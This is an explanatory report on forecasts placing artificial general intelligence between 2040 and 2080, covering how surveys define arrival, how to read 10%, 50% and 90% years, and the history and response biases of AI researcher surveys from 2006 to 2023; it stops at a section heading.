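# Forecasts that place artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2080: their sources and their uncertainty

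## What is being forecast, and how to read a date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports 19 known surveys on when AGI might arrive, the first published in 1972. Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and mathematical models have also produced dates. Many of these forecasts fall between 2040 and 2080.

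Most of the forecasts that place AGI between 2040 and 2080 give a 50% year, the year by which a person or group thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Someone who answers "2050" therefore also gives an even chance that AGI will arrive after 2050 or never. The date is the middle of a spread that usually covers many decades, and it means little unless the reader knows what would count as arrival and what the forecasters had to assume.

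### What would count as arrival

Few of the big surveys ask about AGI by name. When Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of researchers in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they deliberately avoided the term because existing terms would have tied the questionnaire to particular camps. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead. Other surveys use the same abbreviation for different things. Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019, mostly used it to mean "human-level machine intelligence". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's latest survey, which drew 2,778 researchers in October 2023. That survey kept "high-level" but defined HLMI much more strictly. It also asked some respondents about a second event, the full automation of labor (FAOL).

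Two more definitions come from the Forecasting Research Institute. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier contests) forecast when a system would pass four tests, which Hadshar lists in an account of the results. In spring 2026, the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecast AGI under that name, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's definition.

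| Source | Event | How much work | Compared with whom | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | HLMI | Most professions | A typical human | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | HLMI | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | The median human paid to do the task | None |
| Grace and colleagues | HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than the workers |
| Grace and colleagues | FAOL | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than the workers |
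| XPT | "Advanced AI" | Four tests, none of them a job | Varies by test | None |
| LEAP | AGI | 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | At most five times the cost of human labor |

Grace and colleagues' two events are the hardest to bring about. Failure at even one task, manual or mental, is enough to delay HLMI in their sense, and machines must do the work both better and more cheaply than human workers. They soften this by telling respondents to ignore cases where being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury. Müller and Bostrom require far less. Machines could fail at a large minority of professions and still qualify, and they need not be cheaper than workers. It is hard to say how much less this requires, because "most" could refer to most of the professions on a list or to the professions most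 working people hold. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should perhaps have specified which. One expert who wrote back to them also could not say what a typical human was.

The wording used by Zhang and colleagues falls between these two. It does not require machines to do the last tenth of tasks, and because it refers to what machines can do "collectively", the rest can be divided among many different machines.

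LEAP's definition is hard to rank because it is looser in some ways and stricter in others. It leaves out manual work, so slow progress in robotics cannot delay the date, and its cost limit is much looser than that of Grace and colleagues. But the system must match a very good professional in every occupation the definition covers. It must also be on sale, whereas Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". The LEAP panelists forecast the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and that agreement could easily come some years after the technology does.

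The XPT's four tests are probably the easiest to meet. One system has to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. A system could do all of this and still be unable to do a person's job. The superforecasters seem to have agreed. Their 50% year for the four tests was 2060, but when the organizers defined AGI in a follow-up survey as cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labor, or an equally profound transformation, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance of it by 2070. The comparison is rough because the follow-up had more respondents and lacked the tournament's incentives, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

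Some forecasts, including several of the model-based ones, concern transformative AI, which need not be general. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. He meant it to be a broader term than AGI. Readers tended to picture a smaller change, so Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change after the industrial revolution is much larger than any change after the Black Death or the two world wars.

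Whether transformative AI should come before or after AGI depends on how one defines transformative AI. Ajeya Cotra, who built the best-known model of its arrival, considered HLMI, as Grace and colleagues define it, the stronger condition, because machines that only complement human workers might already transform the economy. The XPT's follow-up survey instead required a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%, and under that definition transformative AI is the stronger condition. The median superforecaster gave it a 3.8% chance by 2070, less than a third of the chance given to AGI, and the experts gave it 16%, against 25% for AGI.

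All these boundaries become less clear as the technology approaches them. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which is easy to see from the valley but hard to locate once walkers are in the mist. Ord notes that a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that the leading systems of the day already counted as AGI. He would set a higher standard but calls the matter debatable. It could hardly be debatable under the definition used by Grace and colleagues, which requires machines to be capable of every task.

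### The 10%, 50% and 90% years

Suppose a forecaster, Ines, has settled on a definition of AGI. At the end of 2026 she gives it a 10% chance of arriving by 2032, 30% by 2040, 50% by 2050, 65% by 2060, 80% by 2080 and 90% by 2110. Joined up on a graph, these points make a cumulative distribution, a curve that shows the chance that AGI has arrived by each year. The curve can only rise or stay flat. Her 10%, 50% and 90% years are 2032, 2050 and 2110, and her 80% interval runs from 2032 to 2110, a span of 78 years.

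Ines's curve gives information that the single answer "2050" leaves out. It is steepest from 2032 to 2040, rising 2.5 percentage points a year, so she would name a year in the mid-2030s as the single most likely. Yet she thinks there is only about a one-in-five chance that AGI will exist by 2036. The most likely year (the mode) comes well before the 50% year (the median) because the curve has a long right tail, since AGI could arrive very late but cannot arrive in the past.

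A forecaster's 50% year moves later if time passes without AGI. Suppose she gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2060. If it has not arrived by 2040, the 30% is ruled out and 70% remains. Half of that 70% falls between 2040 and 2060, so her 50% year is now 2060. It has slipped by ten years even though she has not changed her mind. A slipping date is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster was wrong, but the dates of forecasters who are wrong slip too.

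A forecast's most likely year, or mode, can differ from its median, and newspapers have confused the two. Daniel Kokotajlo led the work on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes its makers within a couple of years. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaks in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median is 2030, and its 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. When the *AI 2027* team published new forecasts, several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, compared the old most likely year with the new medians. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* called the comparison wrong, but granted that the team had not displayed the matching figures very prominently. Ord argues that even a correctly labelled median misleads most listeners.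 If the median is four years away, they hear "between three and five years", when the forecaster means anything from next year to a quarter of a century away, with a one-in-five chance of falling outside even that range.

Survey respondents each supply three points, either by naming a year for each of three probabilities or by giving a probability for each of three years, and the analysts fit a smooth curve through them. Zhang and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a standard two-parameter curve, and noted its main defect: it always rises to 100% eventually, so it can't represent a respondent who thinks HLMI may never come. Müller and Bostrom offered a "never" option but left those answers out of their averages. At the 90% step 16.5% of respondents chose it, so the median 90% year of 2075 covers only those who named a year. Counting "never" as later than any date would have moved that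 median later. The choice between mean and median matters even more. Respondents could name any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers pulled the mean 50% year to 2081, while the median was 2040.

### If nothing goes wrong

Many of these dates are conditional. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and Grace and colleagues included the same assumption in their HLMI question but not in their FAOL question. Under this assumption, respondents could ignore the chance of nuclear war or a pandemic that closes laboratories. If Ines gave her numbers on these terms but thinks there is a 10% chance that some catastrophe will soon stop AI research for good, her overall chance of AGI is 45% by 2050 and reaches 50% in about 2054. The correction is small unless a forecaster is very pessimistic about such catastrophes.

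Deliberate restraint is harder to classify, because some people would consider a treaty that halts the training of large models a major negative disruption and others would consider it sound policy. The surveys don't specify which reading respondents should adopt. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, ran into the same ambiguity. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that the supporting documents had implied an allowance for non-technical delays, while some of the forecasters made no such allowance. The group now forecasts what will happen if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Its dates are therefore earlier than the same people's unconditional predictions would be, to the extent that they expect governments to act.

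LEAP's condition makes more difference than either of these. The median expert on the panel gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100. The panel's dates assume that this happens, and give a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If we treat the median answers as one person's views, multiplying each figure by 0.8 removes the assumption and gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance then reaches 50% around 2057, about seven years after the headline date.

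### The main forecasts

The table below lists forecasts by the year they were made, except that everything from Grace and colleagues' three surveys is grouped at the date of the first. The first two rows are small conference polls, one by Baum and colleagues and one by Sandberg and Bostrom, that Müller and Bostrom describe as forerunners of their own. Grace and colleagues list the dates from the "biological anchors" and "semi-informative priors" models and from Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 survey and merged its HLMI and FAOL answers into one curve. The figure for Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users, comes from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Kokotajlo's and Ord's dates both come from Ord.

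| Study or forecaster | Year asked | What they forecast | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues | 2009 | Nobel-level research by machines | 2045 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | HLMI (most professions) | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016, 2022, 2023 | HLMI (every task) | 2061, 2060, 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016, 2022, 2023 | FAOL | 2136, 2164, 2116 |
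| Adamczewski | 2023 (same data) | HLMI and FAOL combined | 2073 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | HLMI (over 90% of tasks) | 2060 |
| Biological anchors model | 2020 | Transformative AI | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors model | 2021 | AGI | After 2100 |
| XPT superforecasters; experts | 2022 | Four tests | 2060; 2046 |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | AGI | 2043 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI (four conditions, including robotics) | 2033 |
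| Kokotajlo | 2026 | AI equal to top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| LEAP experts; superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050; 2047 |

Harder definitions do not always get later dates. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% year for machines that beat workers at every task. It was earlier than the 50% year superforecasters had given a year before for machines that pass four tests, none of which involves a job. Who answered, and when, evidently matters at least as much as how the event is worded. Wording can still matter enormously within one survey. HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same thing, but the 2023 dates for them are 69 years apart.

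All three dates before 2040 come from 2026, but LEAP's experts also answered that year and gave 2050, so recent forecasts are not always early. 80,000 Hours considers the definition behind the Metaculus figure too strict in one way, because it includes general robotic skills, and too lax in another, because a system could satisfy it without being able to carry out long projects or produce new scientific ideas.

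### Two readings of "between 2040 and 2080"

When people say that experts expect AGI between 2040 and 2080, they may mean that different groups' 50% years fall in that span. Zhang and colleagues meant this when they wrote that most group estimates since 2016 lay between 2040 and 2070. Such a range shows how much the groups' midpoints differ. It does not give the probability that AGI will arrive within those years, or imply that the groups think AGI before 2040 is unlikely. The XPT's experts, for example, gave a 50% year of 2046 with a 90% interval of 2029 to 2097, and its superforecasters gave 2060 with an interval of 2035 to 2120.

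The other meaning is a stretch of years within one group's forecast. The usual source is Müller and Bostrom's poll, in which the 50% years of the four groups fell between 2040 and 2050, and the 90% year for all respondents together was 2075. Taking the overall median of 2040, the respondents put half of the probability before 2040, about 40% between 2040 and 2075, and the last 10% later. The span from 2040 to 2075 is therefore not the period in which they expected HLMI, and a report that quotes only that span omits the earlier half of the forecast.

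Ines's forecast is closer to what a casual reader probably takes the phrase to mean. She puts 50% between 2040 and 2080, 30% before 2040, and 20% after 2080 or never. Real group forecasts tend to be more spread out. Adamczewski calculates that the HLMI curve Grace and colleagues drew from their 2023 survey reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110, so the middle 60% of the probability extends beyond both ends of the 2040 to 2080 range.

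A group's curve also hides disagreement among its members. In Adamczewski's combined version of the same survey, the median respondent gives full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048, but a quarter of respondents put that chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%. The narrow band that Grace and colleagues draw around their group curve shows how precisely they have measured the average, not how closely respondents agree. The band shrank between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew, while respondents continued to disagree.

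Forecasters disagree even when they have the same event in mind. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion from 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch each estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away, respectively. Ord plotted the three distributions together and observed that they had much the same shape and overlapped a good deal, with Erdil's spread over more years than Kokotajlo's. For similar reasons, Adamczewski suggests giving two points on the curve instead of a single 50% year. For the 2023 survey, those would be a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

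## Surveys of AI researchers, 2006 to 2023

Researchers disagreed just as widely in 2006, when Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, a conference marking 50 years since the summer workshop that launched artificial intelligence as a field. Every surviving participant of the 1956 workshop attended, along with other prominent researchers and graduate students. They voted on when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 50 (41%) chose "more than 50 years", another 50 chose "never", and nine expected it within 25 years.

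The organizers never published these results, but they gave them to Müller and Bostrom, who printed a selection. Some of the 50 people who voted "never" were probably objecting to the word "every", since anyone who thought machines could not achieve a single aspect of intelligence had reason to vote that way. In another vote the same day, only 15 of 110 people said that we would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought.

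Baum and colleagues handed out paper questionnaires at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence and got 21 signed responses. The years by which respondents gave a machine a 50% chance of reaching each milestone were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing a Turing test and 2045 for doing Nobel-level research. In 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom collected anonymous answers from 35 people at another conference, 41% of those they asked. The median year by which these respondents gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance was 2050.

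Differences in who was polled may explain some of the apparent shift towards a much earlier expected date over the five years the three polls span. AI@50 drew on the founders and leading figures of the whole field. The 2009 and 2011 polls were taken at AGI conferences, where most attendees think AGI is a sensible thing to work on, and many of the same people attended both.

### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

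Müller and Bostrom wanted a larger and more varied sample, so between November 2012 and May 2013 they sent a short online questionnaire to four groups. The first group had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI; most were theorists, and many were critical of large claims about the field. The other three were the participants of two AGI conferences that had just taken place in Oxford, the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

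| Group | Invited | Replied | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall 50% year, 2040, matches the AGI group's and is eight to ten years earlier than any other group's. AGI conference-goers were a fifth of the people invited but sent 42% of the replies, so the often-quoted 2040 owes a good deal to their high response rate. The most-cited authors' 2050 is a better guide to what senior technical researchers thought in 2013, though it rests on 29 people. The latest 90% year, 2093, comes from a group with even fewer respondents.

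Personal acquaintance probably contributed to these response rates. Müller had organized the philosophy conference, and he and Bostrom had organized one of the Oxford meetings and hosted the other, so both conference groups knew who was writing to them. The two men assumed that most people in the other two groups had never heard of them.

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) unlikely, or a confused idea, would not bother to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s and a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to take part. He called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time", and let them quote him. To find out what other non-respondents thought, they picked 28 at random from the philosophy group and the most-cited authors and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from the most-cited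 group named earlier dates than was typical for that group. The third, from the philosophy conference, named a date later than that group's median but earlier than its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no support for their worry in these replies, though they admitted that the sample was too small for confidence. It was also the wrong sample for the purpose, since anyone who shared Dreyfus's view would have been among the 25 who still did not answer.

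Some of the answers were inconsistent. Nearly 18% of respondents ticked a box saying that no research method would ever contribute to HLMI, but only 4% chose "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing. Respondents rated their own expertise on these questions at an average of 5.85 on a scale from 0 to 9. Müller and Bostrom said that they aimed to "gauge the perception" among experts, not to obtain well-founded predictions.

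### Experts outside the AGI conferences

Two AI researchers suspected that the early dates resulted from who was surveyed. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni wrote to 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society, and 80 replied, including Geoffrey Hinton and Rodney Brooks. He asked when "superintelligence" would arrive, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. These answers are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because superintelligence is harder to achieve and "more than 25 years" covers both 2042 and 3000.

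*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) tested whether experts with no special interest in AGI would be more cautious than Müller and Bostrom's respondents. Walsh guessed that they would be, and noted that only 29 of the 170 replies to the earlier survey came from leading AI researchers. In January and February 2017 he surveyed 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 roboticists, using Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The AI authors gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2061 and the roboticists by 2065, both more than two decades later than Müller and Bostrom's overall figure. The surveys were four years apart, and Walsh had thought that recent advances in deep learning might have brought the date forward.

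Walsh also surveyed 548 readers of a news website, who had followed a link from an article about a program that beat top poker players. Their 50% year was 2039, almost the same as that of Müller and Bostrom's respondents. The readers were mostly young and well educated and had just read about the program's win, so they don't represent the general public well. Their 90% year was 2060, about half a century earlier than the AI authors' 2109 and the roboticists' 2118.

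The dates 2061 and 2065 are approximate. Respondents chose from a list on which 2075 came immediately after 2050, and Walsh interpolated between the two. The experts' dates for a 90% probability fall after 2100, the last date on the list. Walsh does not report response rates, and he kept sending questionnaires to roboticists until he had at least 100 replies. His main finding does not depend on the interpolation, because any date between 2050 and 2075 is well after 2040.

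For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee approached randomly chosen attendees at three conferences in the summer of 2018. Two were large general meetings in Stockholm, and the third, in Prague, was devoted to human-level AI. They collected 406 email addresses and got 164 complete replies (40%). They asked when AI systems could do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human, and avoided terms such as AGI.

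The median respondent expected AI systems collectively to be able to do 50% of all tasks in 10 years (2028), 90% in 25 years (2043) and 99% in 50 years (2068). For a single system, the median date was about 2050 for 90% of tasks and again 2068 for 99%. Fifteen people gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years, which Gruetzemacher and his co-authors took to mean "never".

People at the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates and narrower ranges than those in Stockholm. Both groups answered the same questions in the same summer, so this is the clearest evidence that researchers drawn to AGI expect it sooner. Zhang and colleagues observed that survey dates had moved further into the future since 2016, but this may reflect who was surveyed rather than a change in opinion, because the earlier polls relied heavily on AGI conferences and most of the later ones did not.

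### Authors at the main machine learning conferences

From 2016, the researchers running the largest surveys wrote to people who had published at leading conferences, a more systematic method than choosing groups of experts. All of these surveys included authors from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, formerly NIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Both conferences select papers by peer review, so every respondent had recently done work that other specialists thought worth publishing.

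*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first of these surveys, and the table lists it alongside the later ones. The numbers in the fourth column are smaller than those in the third because some people received a different question, such as the one on full automation of labor, and others skipped the question or gave unusable answers.

| Year | Whose papers | Replied | Answers used for HLMI | 10% year | 50% year |
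|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 259 | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML | 524 of 2,652 (20%) | 289 | — | 2060 |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML (random half) | 738 (17%) | 461 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Those two and four other venues | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |

The 2016 survey ran from 3 May to 28 June. It took about 12 minutes to complete, was confidential and offered a financial reward. The invitation did not mention the topic, so that people with strong views on it would have no special reason to accept. The respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years.

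Grace and her co-authors compared this result with Walsh's, which was almost the same, and concluded that experts outside machine learning shared their respondents' view. They called Walsh's question almost identical to theirs, but he had used Müller and Bostrom's much looser definition. They also say that looser definitions should produce earlier dates. The agreement could mean that Walsh's respondents were more cautious, or that neither group paid much attention to the exact definition.

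In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the 2018 conferences. In March 2020 they sent a corrected version to people whose questionnaire had been missing some questions. Of the 524 people who replied, 214 left the forecasting questions blank and 14 gave impossible or unintelligible answers. The remaining 296 were 11% of everyone contacted, and 289 of them gave usable dates for HLMI. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. Zhang and colleagues also reanalyzed the 2016 answers with their own averaging method, got 2058, and described researchers' views as stable.

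Their main sample, however, considered an easier event than the 2016 respondents had, covering over 90% of tasks instead of all of them. If the respondents took the definitions seriously, giving the same date for an easier event means they were slightly more pessimistic than the 2016 respondents. The date is also 17 years later than the one Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee got a year earlier for nearly the same event. That earlier survey included people from a human-level AI conference and asked everyone for the year at which a given probability is reached, a wording that tends to produce earlier dates.

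#### The people who answered twice

Zhang and colleagues were also the first in this field to survey the same people again. They wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, using the original, stricter definition of HLMI. Eighty-four replied, and 49 gave answers that could be matched to their earlier ones. This group's 50% year was 2062 in the 2016 survey and 2076 three years later.

The same people answered both times, so the change in this panel's forecast can't come from a change in participants, as it could in the earlier surveys. It can't come from the definition of HLMI either, which stayed the same. The passage of time without HLMI would probably have pushed the forecast back by only a year or two, but the group moved it back by 14 years.

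The change was not statistically significant, and chance could easily produce a shift of that size among only 49 people whose answers varied very widely. It is weak evidence that researchers grew more cautious between 2016 and 2019, and somewhat better evidence that their forecasts were not moving sharply toward earlier dates, which makes the 2023 result more surprising.

### Thirteen years in fourteen months

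Grace and colleagues repeated their survey between 12 June and 3 August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They had to share the list of NeurIPS and ICML authors with another survey, so they wrote to a randomly chosen half. The 50% year was 2060, one year earlier than in the 2016 survey. They ran the survey again on a much larger scale between 5 and 24 October 2023, and the 50% year was 2047.

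The change is clearest in how long researchers expected to wait. The even-chance date was 45 years away in 2016 and 37 years away in 2022, so the wait had shortened by roughly as much time as had passed. By October 2023 it was 24 years, more than a third shorter than it had been a little over a year earlier.

A journalist who wrote in early 2023 that researchers expected high-level machine intelligence around 2060 would have been quoting a survey less than a year old, but by that autumn the date was 13 years off from what researchers then expected. The narrow band of statistical error around each year's figure doesn't account for the possibility that opinion itself may soon shift.

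It is less clear what researchers had learned in the meantime. Grace and colleagues mention the launch of ChatGPT, two widely signed public letters about AI risk, and the first moves by governments to regulate the technology. ChatGPT and the other advances of that year were evidence about what machines could do. The letters and government actions were not evidence of this kind, but they may have led researchers to think about a question that many had never considered closely. Over the same period, forecasts for 32 single tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Most of those tasks were already expected fairly soon, so their forecasts had less room to move, but the small shift suggests that researchers had revised their general outlook more than their view of any particular task.

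The 10% year went from 2025 in the 2016 survey to 2029 in 2022 and 2027 in 2023. It was therefore two years later in 2023 than in 2016, even though the 50% year was 14 years earlier. The gap between the 10% and 50% years shrank from 36 years to 20. Researchers had mostly moved probability from the second half of the century to the 2030s and 2040s.

#### Could the sample explain it?

The previous survey covered authors from NeurIPS and ICML. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also contacted authors from the International Conference on Learning Representations, the AAAI conference, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. If authors at these added venues had expected AGI much sooner, including them would have made the forecast date earlier even if no one had changed their mind.

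Grace and colleagues split the 2023 respondents into those who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the total, and those who had published only at the four new venues. The dates by which the two groups gave HLMI a 50% chance were three months apart, so leaving out the newcomers would make almost no difference to the 13-year drop.

Chance is also an implausible explanation for the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues ran a significance test on the half of respondents who had named years for given probabilities, trimming the most extreme answers so that a few very distant dates could not determine the result. The expected wait was about 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, with a confidence interval of roughly 7.6 to 17.4 years. The other half had given probabilities for fixed years, a wording that reliably produces later dates. Their even-chance date in 2023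 was still closer, at 34 years away, than the 37 years given by both halves combined in 2022.

AI Impacts, the research project behind the surveys, notes that the order and flow of the questions changed somewhat between 2022 and 2023. Only 73% of those who started the 2022 survey finished it, compared with 95% in 2023. No one has published a comparison of the same individuals' answers in both years, as Zhang and colleagues did for 2016 and 2019, so we can't tell how many people changed their minds or by how much. None of this seems able to explain a shift of 13 years, so researchers most likely did come to expect HLMI much sooner.

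### Who answered, and who did not

Response rates in the conference surveys fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023. These rates are ordinary for this kind of survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations, like theirs in 2023, was about 10%. But the results can still be misleading if the people who reply think differently from those who don't.

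When Grace presented the 2023 results from *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) online, a commenter objected that many AI researchers are not much concerned about the risks of AI, so they may never have opened the survey and would probably have answered it differently. The objection was mainly about risk, but it could also apply to dates if people who expect high-level machine intelligence soon are keener to talk about it.

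Nearly all of the people who did not respond never opened the questionnaire, which partly addresses the concern that views about AGI determined who took part. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, about 15,200 never opened it, and another 492 opened it but answered nothing. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. It also offered $50 or an equivalent gift, which attracts people whatever they think about AGI, after a trial in which payment substantially raised the response rate.

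The concealment was only partial. The emails linked to the earlier surveys and named some of the researchers and their institutions, and the series was well known by 2023, so a recipient with strong views could have guessed what the survey would ask about.

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Several groups were underrepresented:

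| Group | How common among those who replied |
|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common as among those who did not reply |
| Women | 66% as common as among those who did not reply |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to reply as the average person contacted |

Underrepresenting a group distorts the date only if that group holds different views about it. Expected dates for HLMI did not differ significantly by citation count or years in the field, but respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the rest. Asia was only modestly underrepresented, so correcting for this would probably make the date less than a year earlier.

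The shortage of people from industry is a bigger problem, because companies build the largest AI systems and their staff see results before anyone else. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues also found that academics were more likely to reply than people in industry, and that researchers with a strong publication record were less likely to reply. In 2016, Grace and her co-authors found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin between those who replied and those who didn't. All these checks are limited because they compare people by characteristics that appear on a website or publication list, which usually don't include their opinions about AGI.

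Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a survey in which people preoccupied with AGI clearly dominated. It describes the respondents, admitting that this is an oversimplification, as junior AI professionals who expect HLMI by 2040. Half of them expected it by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that its consequences would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. In the 2023 survey of conference authors, 38% gave that outcome a chance of 10% or more, and the 50% year for HLMI was 2047. If committed believers in early AGI had dominated the 2023 survey, its results should have looked much more like those of the survey Epoch AI discusses.

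In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% said so about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that few respondents had an ideological interest in the subject. That seems right, but it also means that the 2047 date comes mostly from people who had not thought a great deal about the question. They typically spent about 16 minutes on the whole survey. They are experts on how current AI systems work, but this may not make them good at forecasting when HLMI will arrive. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that specialists have often forecast poorly in their own subjects.

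Participation bias could still be moving the date by several years in either direction. Müller and Bostrom's poll gives the clearest measure of its possible size, because an eager AGI group made the overall figure eight to ten years earlier than everyone else's. No one has found a comparable group of enthusiasts in the conference surveys. To explain the drop between the surveys of summer 2022 and autumn 2023, the bias would also have to have changed greatly, and their response rates were nearly the same.

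### Since October 2023

Grace and her colleagues ran the survey again in 2024. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer data in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon". AI Impacts also wrote in its October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods that they were coming soon. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have been published.

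Other recent surveys of researchers have had different aims. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examines the reasons for disagreement about catastrophe. Its survey was emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. With roughly a hundred respondents, some of them from an AI safety fellowship, it could not replace a survey of thousands. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This result does not show when they expect AGI.

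The latest large survey of AI researchers to publish forecast dates is still the one from October 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, relies on it for researchers' views but cautions that such surveys may overrepresent people optimistic about the field's potential. The survey's 2047 date is now more than three years old, and the last measured change in that date was 13 years over a 14-month period.

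Researchers may well have brought the date forward again since 2023, but the closest recent evidence does not settle it. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP experts gave a date of 2050. They are a standing panel, not a sample of conference authors, and their forecast uses a different definition, so it can't be read as an update of the 2023 figure.

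## How wording and averaging move the survey dates

The 2023 survey assigned questions to researchers at random. Some were asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labor (FAOL). Half were asked to name years and half to name probabilities. Randomly assigned groups of several hundred people should hold much the same views on average, so a large gap between their answers must come from the wording of the questions. Both differences in wording moved the dates by more than the 13-year drop in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023.

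### Every task or every occupation

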